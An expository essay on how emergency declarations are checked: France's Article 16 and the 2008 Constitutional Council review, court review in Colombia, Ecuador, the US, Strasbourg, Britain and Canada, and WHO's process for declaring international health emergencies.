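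De Gaulle's decision of 29 September ended the emergency without giving reasons, and a second decision that day kept several measures in force, some until July 1962 and others until parliament chose a date. Chevallier accepts the extension for the special courts, which needed time to finish their cases. But he condemns it for the rules on detention, publications and criminal procedure, arguing that only an ordinary law should restrict people's rights once the constitution is fully back in force.

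The remaining possibility was a challenge in court. In *Rubin de Servens*, decided on 2 March 1962 and reproduced in Guillaumin's *La justiciabilité des actes de l'administration*, several people challenged the decision creating one of the military courts. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, classed the decision to invoke Article 16 as an "act of government", a type of political decision that French courts do not review. It therefore could not judge whether the decision was lawful or how long it remained in force. It also refused to review the creation of the military court, because that was a matter for legislation and the president had been exercising legislative power. The Sénat report notes that administrative courts can still review measures that a government would normally take by decree. But nobody could make the president give up the powers except by trying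 him for high treason.

### The amendment of 2008

A committee on constitutional reform proposed in 1993 that the Council should be able to find that the conditions no longer held. A second committee took up the idea in 2007, and parliament added a paragraph to Article 16 in July 2008. It sets out two stages:

- **After 30 days**, the president of either chamber, 60 deputies or 60 senators may ask the Council whether the conditions in the first paragraph still hold.
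- **After 60 days**, the Council must examine the question without being asked, and it may do so again at any time after that.

In both cases the Council must reply as quickly as possible in a public opinion. The French text, in the Assemblée nationale's *Constitution*, calls this reply an *avis*, or opinion. The English version, in the Constitute Project's *France 1958 (rev. 2008)*, calls it a "decision", which makes the Council sound more powerful than it is.

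A majority in parliament cannot block the question, because about a tenth of the deputies or a sixth of the senators is enough to raise it. The Assembly has at most 577 members and the Senate at most 348. The review at 60 days happens even if nobody in parliament dares to ask for it. Both features address a weakness of the American system, in which the president's supporters in Congress can stop the clock.

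If these rules had applied in 1961, members of parliament could have gone to the Council from 23 May, four weeks after the putsch collapsed. On about 22 June, the Council would have had to examine the question without being asked, and de Gaulle would have continued the emergency for its last 99 days either with the Council's approval or against its published advice. What Noël wrote fifteen years afterwards suggests that the advice might well have been to stop, but he was writing long after the event, and the Council would have had to overcome its own loose reading of the second condition.

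### How much is an opinion worth?

The Sénat report explains that the amendment limits the Council to an opinion because the decision to keep the powers belongs to the president, as guardian of the constitution, and was not meant to pass to the Council. An adverse opinion was still expected to oblige him to stop. If he refused, parliament could consider removing him under Article 68 for a breach of duty "manifestly incompatible" with his office.

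Removal is a remote threat. Two thirds of the members of each chamber must vote to begin the process, and two thirds of the two chambers together must vote to finish it, so a president is safe with the support of just over a third of either chamber. A published opinion against the president may be a stronger restraint. Chevallier thought it morally and politically impossible for a president to defy one. No president has tested this, and Chevallier was writing when French politics was dominated by de Gaulle, who staked his authority on referendums.

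An adverse opinion could also influence the people who carry out the president's orders. Prefects, police chiefs and generals would have an official legal finding that the emergency was over, which is a better reason to hesitate than their own doubts. The half-hearted soldiers and police in Seoul had no such finding. A French court might also treat an adverse opinion as a reason to reconsider *Rubin de Servens*, but the amendment does not require this.

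A favourable opinion lends the Council's authority to the president but leaves him free to ignore the next opinion, so a timid Council could do more harm than having no Council.

The Sénat report defends the lack of any such review in the first 30 days, arguing that the president should be free to judge whether the circumstances justify using the powers. This is partly reasonable, since a second opinion during a coup could waste time or encourage the rebels. The Council also publishes an opinion at the start, but it describes the situation on the first day, and a crisis can be over by the third, as it was in 1961. For the next four weeks, nobody has the right to ask the Council whether the powers are still justified. South Africa's Assembly has to vote within 21 days, so France's 30-day wait is a political choice rather than the shortest period a country in crisis could manage.

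The second condition creates another difficulty, because if parliament can meet, collect 60 signatures and send a request to a working Council, the constitutional authorities are largely functioning. On a strict reading, a successful request would be strong evidence for ending the emergency. In a real collapse, with members of parliament in hiding or under arrest, the procedure might not work at all. The Council's loose reading in 1961 avoids the paradox, but it makes the condition much easier to satisfy.

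### Who sits on the Council

The Council's independence depends partly on its appointment rules. Article 56, as given in the Università di Teramo's *Constitution du 4 octobre 1958 (extraits)*, provides for nine members who serve a single nine-year term, with a third leaving every three years. The president of the Republic and the presidents of the two chambers each appoint three. The single term removes the hope of reappointment as a reason to please anyone, and a new president inherits a Council that others have chosen.

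The president has extra influence because he also chooses which member presides over the Council. According to Vie publique (2016), an official information service, any citizen with full civil and political rights is eligible for appointment, although in practice appointees tend to have recognised legal or political experience. Former presidents of the Republic are members for life, so a president who had used Article 16 could later help to judge a successor's use of it. The Senate voted narrowly in 2008 to end their life membership, but the deputies kept it.

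Parliament's committees can now veto the president's nominees, but only if at least three fifths of the votes cast in the two committees combined are against. In February 2025 President Macron nominated Richard Ferrand, a close political ally, to preside over the Council. Of the 97 votes cast, 58 were against him, one short of the 59 needed to block him. Even if Ferrand proves independent, a presiding member whom most of the voting legislators opposed would have trouble persuading the public that an emergency was genuine, and an advisory body has little to rely on except persuasion.

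No president has invoked Article 16 since 1961, so the review introduced by the 2008 amendment has never taken place. After the Paris attacks of 2015, the government used a statutory state of emergency, which the review does not cover. The amendment may have helped discourage presidents from using Article 16, but the article's two strict conditions and the availability of easier powers are enough to explain why they haven't used it.

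### Colombia: a court that can annul

Colombia's governments ruled under a state of siege for much of the period from 1949 to 1991. The 1991 constitution limited how long emergencies could last and required the government to send its emergency decrees to the Constitutional Court for review the day after issuing them. If the government fails to send them, the Court reviews them anyway. In 1992 the Court held that it could also review the declaration of emergency itself, including whether the facts justified it.

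The Court asks whether the events happened, whether they were serious and out of the ordinary, and whether the government's normal powers were too weak to deal with them. For an economic, social or ecological emergency, the events must also be new or have suddenly worsened. The president has some latitude in judging how serious the events are, but not in establishing whether they occurred.

On 2 July 2023, Colombia's President Gustavo Petro declared a 30-day emergency in La Guajira, a dry northern region where Indigenous children were dying of malnutrition and many people had no clean water. The Constitutional Court struck it down 92 days later, on 2 October. It ruled that the crisis was chronic and that the government should have used its ordinary powers or asked Congress for new ones, though it did not dispute that people were suffering. The Court let the measures on water stay in force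 for a year because the El Niño weather pattern threatened to worsen the water shortage.

The next case began in January 2025, when fighting between two armed groups in Catatumbo, near the Venezuelan border, killed dozens of people and drove tens of thousands from their homes. Petro declared a state of internal disturbance on 24 January. On 29 April, 95 days later, the Court upheld the declaration where it rested on the surge in fighting, the attacks on civilians and the mass displacement. It rejected the parts based on older problems such as coca growing, poverty and the long-standing presence of guerrillas. The Court thus certified some of the grounds for the emergency and rejected others, which a parliament voting on whether to extend an emergency can hardly do.

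Both rulings came after the emergency period had ended, so the Court could still undo decrees and warn future presidents but could not shorten the emergency. The Court moved sooner in January 2026, when it provisionally suspended a national economic emergency that Petro had declared on 22 December, after Congress rejected his tax bill. The suspension still came more than five weeks after the declaration, when the emergency's 30 days had already run out.

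### Ecuador: faster rulings, repeated declarations

Ecuador's president must notify the National Assembly and the Constitutional Court within 48 hours of declaring a "state of exception", which can last 60 days and be extended for another 30. The Assembly can revoke it, and the Court must review it immediately, even if no one asks it to.

This review can take only days. Ecuador's Constitutional Court upheld the first Covid-19 emergency on 19 March 2020, three days after the declaration, accepting the pandemic as a public calamity. It approved further emergencies that year, but in August it told the government to prepare to manage the disease under ordinary law. On 21 December President Lenín Moreno declared another emergency, with a night curfew, citing holiday crowds and a new variant of the virus. The Court struck it down six days later because he had not shown that ordinary powers were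 insufficient. The virus was still a threat, but the government had had nine months to prepare.

The Court was probably able to rule in three days largely because WHO had already called Covid-19 a pandemic, so the judges did not have to establish the main fact themselves. Claims about armed gangs have been harder to assess. In 2024 President Daniel Noboa argued that Ecuador was in an internal armed conflict. After the Court struck down an emergency in five provinces that relied on this argument, he regained emergency powers within weeks by declaring a new emergency in seven provinces, citing serious internal unrest instead.

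A power to annul also gives a president a stronger motive to attack the court. In August 2025 President Noboa of Ecuador led a march in Quito against the Constitutional Court, which had suspended parts of his security laws. He also tried to hold a referendum on letting the Assembly impeach the Court's judges, but the Court blocked the question. A French president unhappy with the Constitutional Council's opinion would not need to attack the Council, because he could ignore the opinion.

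## Can courts decide whether a declared emergency exists?

The constitutional courts of Colombia and Ecuador review every emergency declaration automatically. In most countries, a court reviews a declaration only if somebody sues, and the judges have some choice about how much of the government's case to examine. They may ask whether the events described in the trigger occurred (existence), whether the law, correctly read, gives the government this power in this situation (coverage), or whether the measures went further than the emergency required (proportionality).

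A government can lose on any of these grounds, with different consequences. If a court finds that no emergency existed, the government loses the declaration and every power that depends on it. If it loses on coverage, it gives up one power but keeps the declaration and can immediately try another power. If it loses on proportionality, it has to narrow its measures.

Judges often prefer to decide what a statute covers or whether a measure is proportionate, rather than whether an emergency exists. Those questions are their ordinary work, and answering them lets judges rule against a government without saying it misjudged a danger. The South Korean Constitutional Court was unusually direct in finding that no crisis justified martial law.

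### The president as sole judge

A 1795 statute let the president call out the militia if the country was invaded or in "imminent danger of invasion". In 1814, during the war with Britain, the president called for troops, and Jacob Mott refused to report for duty in the New York militia. A court martial fined him $96. When an official seized his goods to collect the fine, Mott sued, arguing among other things that nobody had shown that the danger was real.

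In *Martin v. Mott* (1827) the US Supreme Court held unanimously that only the president could decide whether the danger existed, and that his decision bound everyone else. Justice Joseph Story reasoned that soldiers cannot wait for proof before they obey, and that the president may have evidence he cannot safely reveal. He added, as a rule for reading statutes, that a law that lets someone act on his own opinion of certain facts makes him the sole judge of those facts. Story relied on elections and on Congress to deal with a president who abused the power.

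This was an easy case for such a broad rule. British troops had burned Washington in August 1814, and the man who doubted the danger was a private who had disobeyed an order. Story's worry about soldiers each deciding for themselves has little bearing on a judge who hears the evidence later. Governments have nevertheless cited the case ever since as authority that courts may not review the basis for a declaration.

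The Supreme Court set a limit in *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932). New wells in East Texas had flooded the market with oil, and many producers were ignoring the state's production limits. In August 1931 Governor Ross Sterling declared four counties in a state of insurrection and sent the National Guard to enforce the limits. The producers sued, and the trial court found that there had been no uprising and that the civil courts were open.

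Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes accepted that a governor has wide discretion to decide that disorder requires troops, and a "range of honest judgment" about how to suppress it. But he held that courts can decide whether an official has exceeded that discretion, because otherwise a governor could override any right by declaring an emergency. He found no military necessity for controlling the producers' output. The Court thus reviewed what the troops did but not the governor's decision to call them out, although the facts that led it to reject the measures would also have been grounds for rejecting the declaration.

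### Tariffs and troops, 2025–2026

Two recent American disputes reached the Supreme Court, and in both the majority decided on coverage.

The first concerned tariffs. In 2025, President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to tax imports (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). That Act applies only to an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The United States has run a trade deficit every year since 1976, so there was an obvious argument that the deficit was neither unusual nor extraordinary. A similar argument defeated Colombia's La Guajira declaration.

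The Supreme Court never reached that argument. On 20 February 2026 it held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) notes that the decision upheld a lower court's ruling against two sets of tariffs. The Supreme Court did not review the facts of either emergency, and both declarations could still support other measures under the Act. The US Court of International Trade had come a little closer in May 2025, when it held that the drug-related tariffs did not "deal with" the threat, as the Act requires, but it did not question that the threat was an emergency.

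In the National Guard cases, lower courts did review the facts. Trump took control of Guard units in California, Oregon and Illinois to protect immigration officers and their buildings from protesters. The statute allows this if there is an invasion, a rebellion or a danger of rebellion, or if the president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. His lawyers cited *Martin v. Mott* and argued that no court could question his finding.

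The federal appeals court for the western states rejected that argument in June 2025 in the California case, but it reviewed the president's finding very leniently. It asked only whether the finding fell within what Hughes had called a range of honest judgement, and concluded that it probably did, since protesters in Los Angeles had thrown objects at officers and damaged federal property. In October a trial judge in Oregon applied the same test to much smaller protests in Portland and found that the president's decision was "simply untethered to the facts".

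Trump took control of the Illinois Guard on 4 October, and April Perry, a trial judge in Chicago, blocked the deployment five days later. She found the federal officials' account of the violence unreliable, partly because grand juries had refused to charge some of the protesters agents had arrested. An appeals court agreed that the deployment should stop but let the troops remain under federal control. GBH (2025), a Boston broadcaster, reports that both courts rejected the claim that there was a rebellion or a danger of one.

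At the Supreme Court, the dispute turned to the phrase "regular forces". The law professor Marty Lederman had argued in a brief that it means the US military, while the government assumed it meant civilian federal officers. According to Law Dork, a legal newsletter, the Court asked for further arguments on this point and six justices provisionally accepted Lederman's reading. On that reading, the president may call up the Guard only where he could lawfully send the army and the army would not be enough. The government had not identified any law that let it use the army in Chicago, so it lost on 23 December 2025. The justices did not have to decide how violent the city was.

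That order was preliminary. Trump then announced that he would withdraw the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that he promised to return, perhaps "in a much different and stronger form". It identifies two routes the Court left open: a claim of inherent constitutional power, and the Insurrection Act, an older statute on the domestic use of troops. A finding that Chicago faced no rebellion would have been harder to get around, because it would have undermined the factual case for either route.

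### Strasbourg's margin of appreciation

The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to suspend, or "derogate from", some rights in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The state may take only the measures that the situation strictly requires. The European Court of Human Rights makes the final decision on whether both conditions are met. Until 1998, a separate commission examined complaints first.

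The Court first ruled on such an emergency in *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961). Ireland had held Gerard Lawless without trial from July to December 1957, during a low-level campaign by the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The Court said that judges must decide whether an emergency existed, and defined one as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. It then accepted that the Irish government had "reasonably deduced" an emergency from the existence of a secret army, its attacks across the border and a steady rise in violence. Irish public institutions were still working more or less normally, so it is hard to see how the facts met the Court's definition.

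The Greek government was less successful. Army officers seized power in April 1967, suspended rights and claimed they had prevented a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the Commission, which required an emergency to be actual or imminent, involve the whole nation, threaten organised life and be beyond what normal measures could handle. In 1969 it concluded that Greece had not shown that such an emergency existed. Greece left the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, that December, and military rule lasted until 1974.

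In *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978) the Court reasoned that national authorities are in direct contact with "the pressing needs of the moment" and so are better placed than an international judge to decide whether an emergency exists. It therefore leaves them a wide "margin of appreciation", or room for judgement, subject to European supervision. It has rarely found that a government exceeded this margin by declaring an emergency. One exception is *Dareskizb v. Armenia* (2021), about an emergency that Armenia declared in 2008 after deadly clashes over an election.

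An international court has good reason to be cautious in judging conditions in a distant country. That reason is much weaker for a national court, whose judges live under the same threat as the ministers. British judges nevertheless relied on the Strasbourg cases when they had to decide whether an emergency existed.

### Belmarsh

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government wanted to detain foreign terrorist suspects whom it could not deport because they might face torture at home. It derogated from the right to liberty, and Parliament passed a law allowing the Home Secretary to hold them indefinitely without trial. In *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), known as the Belmarsh case after the London prison that held several of the men, the House of Lords decided a challenge by nine of them.

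They argued that there was no emergency, for three reasons. No attack was imminent, since ministers had said publicly that they had no evidence of a particular threat. The situation was not temporary, because officials would not say when it might end. None of the other 44 members of the Council of Europe had derogated, not even Spain, where bombs on Madrid trains had killed about 190 people in March 2004. Parliament's human rights committee had complained that the Home Secretary had shown it no evidence of an emergency.

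Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, accepted "not without misgiving" that an emergency existed. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that can read secret evidence, had found that one did, and he saw no legal error in its approach. He also reasoned that if Ireland could claim an emergency in 1957, Britain could hardly be wrong to claim one in the more dangerous conditions after 11 September. He gave great weight to the judgment of the government and Parliament because the question was "pre-eminently political". Answering it required predicting what various people around the world might do, and he thought it would have been irresponsible not to err on the side of safety.

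Lord Hoffmann was the only one of the nine judges to conclude that there was no emergency. He accepted that terrorists could kill many people but held that they "do not threaten the life of the nation". He wrote that Hitler had put Britain's survival in doubt but that Al-Qaeda did not. The Independent's *Law lords condemn Blunkett's terror measures* opened with his conclusion that the real threat to the nation came from laws such as these.

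The government lost anyway, by eight votes to one, because the other judges in the majority found the scheme disproportionate and discriminatory. It applied only to foreigners, although some British citizens posed the same kind of threat. It also let suspects go free if they left for another country, and two had left, one for Morocco and one for France. The judges quashed the derogation order and declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention.

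In July 2005, seven months after the Lords' ruling, suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Lord Hoffmann had disagreed with Lord Bingham and his other colleagues about how much harm amounts to a threat to a nation's life. The bombings could not settle that question, and he had never said that an attack was unlikely. Some of the detainees took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which in 2009 accepted that there had been an emergency but, like the Lords, found the detentions disproportionate. It held that judges should look mainly at what the government knew when it derogated, but may take later events into account.

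### Canada: a court says no

Under Canada's War Measures Act, courts could not question whether an emergency existed, because a government proclamation was "conclusive evidence" of war, invasion or insurrection. Parliament replaced that law in 1988 with the Emergencies Act. The first draft of the bill would have allowed the cabinet to declare an emergency if it was "of the opinion" that one existed. Parliament changed this to a belief "on reasonable grounds", and the responsible minister said the change would let people challenge a declaration in court.

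The cabinet used the Act for the first time on 14 February 2022. For more than two weeks, protesters against Covid-19 rules had filled central Ottawa with trucks, and others had blocked border crossings. The declaration led to bans on some public assemblies and the freezing of about 257 bank accounts. The government revoked the declaration nine days later.

Under the Act, a public order emergency must meet two definitions. First, it must arise from a threat to Canada's security, a term the Act takes from the law governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic intelligence agency. The relevant part of that definition requires activities linked to actual or threatened serious violence for a political, religious or ideological purpose. Second, the situation must be a national emergency, too serious for a province to handle and impossible to deal with effectively under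 any other Canadian law.

In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration met neither definition. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The government had asked for a high degree of deference, arguing that the cabinet is at the top of the executive and must act on incomplete information. The appeal judges held that whether to use the Act is a policy choice that deserves deference, but that the cabinet can make that choice only if it can show reasonable grounds to believe that the conditions are met. Those conditions are legal tests, which Parliament had worded precisely.

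The evidence of violence was mixed. On the day of the declaration, police at Coutts, Alberta, arrested 11 people and seized 14 firearms, and they later charged four of those arrested with conspiracy to commit murder. But CSIS had assessed that there was no security threat under its own definition, although its director supported using the Act. Police had also reopened the Ambassador Bridge, the busiest crossing, the day before the declaration, and traffic was moving again at two other Ontario crossings by the time the declaration was made. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026), a summary of the ruling, the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that existing laws could not resolve the situation.

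The Canadian ruling is probably the clearest recent example of judges in an established democracy rejecting a declared emergency. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a commentary on the ruling, contrasts it with the "reflexive deference" that courts in the English legal tradition have usually shown. In the British wartime case of *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), the Home Secretary could detain a person if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that the person had hostile associations. The judges held, with one dissent, that it was enough for him to think he had reasonable cause. The Canadian courts gave nearly the same words their ordinary meaning.

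Even so, the two sides in the Canadian case largely agreed on what had happened, so the judges did not have to establish it. The dispute was about whether those events met the definitions. In ruling on whether an emergency existed, the judges were therefore also ruling on whether the definitions covered those events. Economic damage was a large part of the government's case, but the definition of a security threat does not include it.

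Other bodies had reached the opposite conclusion about the same events. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151. In 2023, the public inquiry that the Act requires after every use found that the government had met the legal standard, although the commissioner, Paul Rouleau, did not consider the factual basis overwhelming. Justice Mosley wrote that he had at first leaned towards the government's view, and that he might have agreed with the decision had he been at the cabinet table.

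The government emphasized that admission in its request for a further appeal, quoted in Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act* (2026). It argued that the judges had used hindsight to decide whether grounds existed instead of asking whether ministers had acted reasonably on what they knew. The appeal court had already said that a judge's sympathy does not make a decision lawful, and that it was judging the cabinet by the facts available on the day. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the case, so the rulings against the government are not yet final. The court's timetable for written arguments runs to May 2027.

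### How far should judges defer?

Story's point about secret evidence is still the most practical argument for deference. A government may have learned of a plot from an informant it cannot expose. But judges can read secret evidence in private, as the immigration tribunal did in the Belmarsh case. Britain also uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who challenge the evidence on behalf of someone who is not allowed to see it. This is a poor substitute for an open hearing, because the advocate usually cannot discuss the evidence with that person.

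Secrecy can also hide a weak case for declaring an emergency. In the Canadian litigation, the government at first listed only six documents as the record of its decision, all of them either the emergency measures or the formal orders approving them. It later released edited minutes of cabinet discussions, and the challengers obtained more evidence from the public inquiry. If the judges had accepted the original list, they would have had almost nothing to review.

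Expertise is another reason to defer. Judges are no better than ministers at predicting what terrorists will do, and usually have less advice. Lord Bingham disliked the word "deference" but reached a similar result by asking which institution is better suited to each question, giving courts a smaller role the more political the question was. Under the Canadian approach, a judge can check whether ministers had evidence for each part of the trigger without making the prediction herself. In Chicago, Judge Perry assessed whether witnesses were reliable, which is also ordinary work for a judge. Such review works best when a trigger has defined parts, as in the Emergencies Act, because a phrase such as "the life of the nation" gives a judge much less to check.

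Defenders of deference also argue that people may die if a court overturns a justified declaration, whereas a government can later correct an unnecessary one. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think both legislators and judges are right to defer in a crisis. They give too little weight to who is harmed by an unnecessary declaration. In the Belmarsh case, the people harmed were a few foreign men who could not vote, while millions of voters may have felt safer. Elections, the remedy Story relied on, are least likely to help in such a case.

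The first argument against deference is that a court that accepts whatever the government tells it lets the government judge its own claim that an emergency exists. A court can instead ask for evidence. This works equally well whether the minister is dishonest or frightened, so judges do not need to detect the government's motives, which one reply to the argument says they do badly.

*Korematsu v. United States* (1944) shows what can happen when judges do not press for that evidence. In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to exclude people from military areas. The army removed more than 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the west coast, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, was convicted for staying, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three. Everyone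 accepted that the country was at war, but the parties disputed whether the danger of spying and sabotage made the exclusion necessary. The majority accepted the army's judgement that it did.

In the early 1980s, researchers found government files that contradicted what the Court had heard. The general in charge had reported that people on the coast were signalling to Japanese submarines, but the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated and found no basis for this. Justice Department lawyers knew about these findings and tried to warn the Court in a footnote that their superiors then weakened. The government had also argued that there was no time to separate the loyal from the disloyal, but the general's original report had said that time was not the problem because he thought nobody could separate them. The War Department had him change the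 passage and ordered the earlier copies destroyed. A federal judge vacated Korematsu's conviction in 1983.

A defender of deference could fairly answer that stricter judges would also have been deceived, since the government withheld the files. This suggests that a duty to disclose contrary evidence matters as much as the standard of review. But the lawyers who wanted to add the footnote would have had a stronger argument for it if the Court had routinely asked what the intelligence agencies thought. The Canadian judges did ask, and gave the CSIS assessment some weight.

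Justice Robert Jackson, who dissented in *Korematsu*, doubted that judges could assess a military claim in wartime. But he argued that a military order lasts only as long as the emergency, while a ruling that approves it creates a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later official with a plausible claim of need. On this view, a court that cannot test the facts should refuse to endorse them. Jackson would have left the army to act on its own responsibility but refused to let the courts help it punish Korematsu. Courts have that option only when the government needs their help.

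### What can a ruling do years later?

Ordinary litigation is usually much slower than the constitutional reviews in South Korea and Ecuador.

| Case | Declaration or first use of the power | Final or latest ruling | Time taken | Finding on the emergency itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Martin v. Mott* | 1814 | February 1827 | over 12 years | Left to the president |
| *Sterling v. Constantin* | August 1931 | December 1932 | 16 months | No military necessity for the measures |
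| *Korematsu* | February 1942 | December 1944 | 2 years 10 months | Military necessity accepted |
| *Lawless* | July 1957 | July 1961 | 4 years | Accepted |
| Greek case | April 1967 | November 1969 | about 2½ years | Rejected |
| Belmarsh (House of Lords) | November 2001 | December 2004 | 3 years 1 month | Accepted, one judge dissenting |
| Canada, Emergencies Act | February 2022 | January 2026 (further appeal pending) | 3 years 11 months so far | Rejected |
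| US emergency tariffs | February and April 2025 | February 2026 | 10 to 13 months | Not reviewed |
| Illinois National Guard | October 2025 | December 2025 (preliminary) | 80 days | Rejected below, not decided by the Supreme Court |

A late ruling is most useful when the measures are still in force. The Law Gazette's *The incompatibility of indefinite detention* points out that the Belmarsh judgment came days before the third anniversary of most of the detentions. The men were still not freed immediately, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. In March 2005 Parliament replaced the scheme with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and also applied to British citizens.

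A late ruling can restore money more easily than lost time. The tariff ruling opened the way for importers to reclaim what they had paid, although the majority did not explain how refunds should work. A court can also clear a person's name many years later, as happened with Korematsu. In Canada, by contrast, the banks had released the accounts long before any judge ruled, and Justin Trudeau, the prime minister who made the declaration, had left office before the appeal judgment. A politician who expects a ruling four years later, when someone else will have to deal with it, has little reason to let it affect a decision during a crisis.

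Temporary court orders can work much faster. Judge Perry stopped the Chicago deployment after five days, and her order stayed in force for the 75 days the Supreme Court took to respond. In such cases, the effective check on the president is one trial judge working from sworn statements and a short hearing. That speed brings back the risk of a mistaken ruling during a real crisis, which a judgment years later largely avoids.

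A late ruling may have its longest-lasting effect on the next declaration. Government lawyers in Canada now have to advise ministers that economic harm alone will not support a public order emergency, unless the Supreme Court decides otherwise. Parliament could also change the test. Justice Mosley acknowledged that a definition written to restrain an intelligence service may be a poor threshold for emergency powers, and the public inquiry recommended removing that definition from the Act. A broader definition would let a government use emergency powers against a crippling blockade that involved no serious violence, but it would leave the courts less to check.

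## How does WHO decide that an outbreak is an international emergency?

Under the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the international spread of disease, a single official, WHO's Director-General, decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A committee of experts advises him. Since the regulations took effect in 2007, WHO has convened such committees for 12 events and declared nine of them emergencies, according to Tribune Online's *Ebola* (2026).

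The Director-General takes advice but decides alone, as a French president does under Article 16. Declaring an emergency gives the Director-General hardly any new powers, unlike the president, who gains almost unlimited ones.

### The definition

The current text of the regulations, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), defines a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an "extraordinary event" that poses a public health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and potentially requires a coordinated international response.

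The regulations do not define "extraordinary", and they set no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries. The disease need not have crossed a border, because a risk of spread is enough. The third part is easy to satisfy because it includes the word "potentially", and almost any serious outbreak might need outside help. Whether an outbreak counts as an emergency therefore depends mostly on whether it is "extraordinary", the vaguest word in the definition.

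### From the first report to the declaration

A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event on its territory that may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). WHO can also use reports from other sources, but it must try to verify them with the government concerned before acting on them.

If the Director-General thinks an emergency is occurring, Article 12 requires him to consult the affected state about this preliminary finding. If the state agrees, he asks the Emergency Committee for its views on temporary recommendations, which are advice to governments on measures such as screening travellers. If he and the state do not agree within 48 hours, he also asks the committee whether there is an emergency, under the procedure in Article 49. The affected state can slow the decision and present its case to the committee, but it cannot seek a postponement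 of the meeting or veto the decision.

When deciding, the Director-General must consider the affected state's information, a decision chart that countries use when reporting outbreaks, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and disruption to international traffic. The regulations assign no weights to these factors. Under Article 49 he makes the "final determination", but he must send every government the committee's views with his decision, so they can see when he has departed from its advice.

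The Director-General also decides when the emergency ends, after consulting the committee and the affected states, which may propose ending it. The temporary recommendations expire after three months unless he extends them, so the committee usually meets every few months. The emergency itself has no expiry date, and the polio emergency, which began in 2014, was still in force more than eleven years later.

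### Who sits on the committee

For each event, the Director-General selects the members of the Emergency Committee from a roster of experts he has appointed, including one at the request of each government. He chooses people with relevant expertise and considers geographical balance. The members should include at least one expert nominated by an affected state. The Director-General decides how long they serve, sets the agenda and supplies the information. The members elect their own chair.

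WHO's *Third Meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025), for example, describes a meeting about mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash. On 25 February 2025, 14 of the committee's 16 members and one of its two advisers joined a five-hour video call. A WHO lawyer explained the committee's mandate and an ethics officer explained the rules on declaring interests. Officials from the invited countries presented their views. The members unanimously advised that the emergency should continue, and the Director-General agreed.

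A committee chosen this way is fairly independent of any one government but not of the Director-General. Members who disagree with him keep their outside jobs, but he decides whether to invite them again.

The Director-General depends on governments, which finance WHO and elect him to a five-year term, renewable once. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who has held the post since 2017, won his second term in May 2022. He made his two most unusual declarations, in July 2022 and May 2026, when he could not run again. There is no evidence that this influenced him, but a final term removes one reason to avoid offending governments.

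### What a declaration changes

During a PHEIC, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as "non-binding advice", but cannot close a border or order a quarantine. Under Article 43, a government may go further than WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would protect health equally well. If its measures significantly disrupt travel or trade, it must give WHO its reasons. WHO can ask the government to reconsider but cannot force it to.

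After the Ebola declaration of May 2026, WHO advised every country against closing its borders or restricting travel and trade. Some governments restricted travel anyway, according to *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), a legal commentary by Reza Khabook on Völkerrechtsblog. Within days the United States, which had left WHO, banned entry for travellers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Uganda and South Sudan. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days and linked the suspension to the football World Cup. Khabook argues that such blanket bans are hard to reconcile with Article 43 and discourage countries from reporting future outbreaks.

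The direct legal effects of a PHEIC fall mostly on WHO. Once the Director-General declares one, WHO may share with all countries information that the affected state supplied in confidence. Under the latest amendments, it must also assess which vaccines, medicines and equipment countries need and work to remove barriers to fair access. Governments agree to help, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources".

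Declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) gives WHO almost no power, but the indirect effects may be larger. Völkerrechtsblog notes that during Covid-19 governments cited the PHEIC in emergency decrees, and courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful and proportionate. The declaration can thus help a national government justify using its own powers.

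### The higher level: a pandemic emergency

Until recently a PHEIC was the only level of alarm. When Tedros called Covid-19 a pandemic in March 2020, the word had no legal meaning under the regulations. In June 2024 governments adopted amendments that created a "pandemic emergency", and these came into force for most countries on 19 September 2025. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

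- It has spread widely to and within several countries.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems to respond.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption.
- It requires rapid, fair and closer international action, with the involvement of whole governments and societies.

A high risk is enough to meet any of the first three criteria. When the Director-General declares a PHEIC, he must now also decide whether it is a pandemic emergency.

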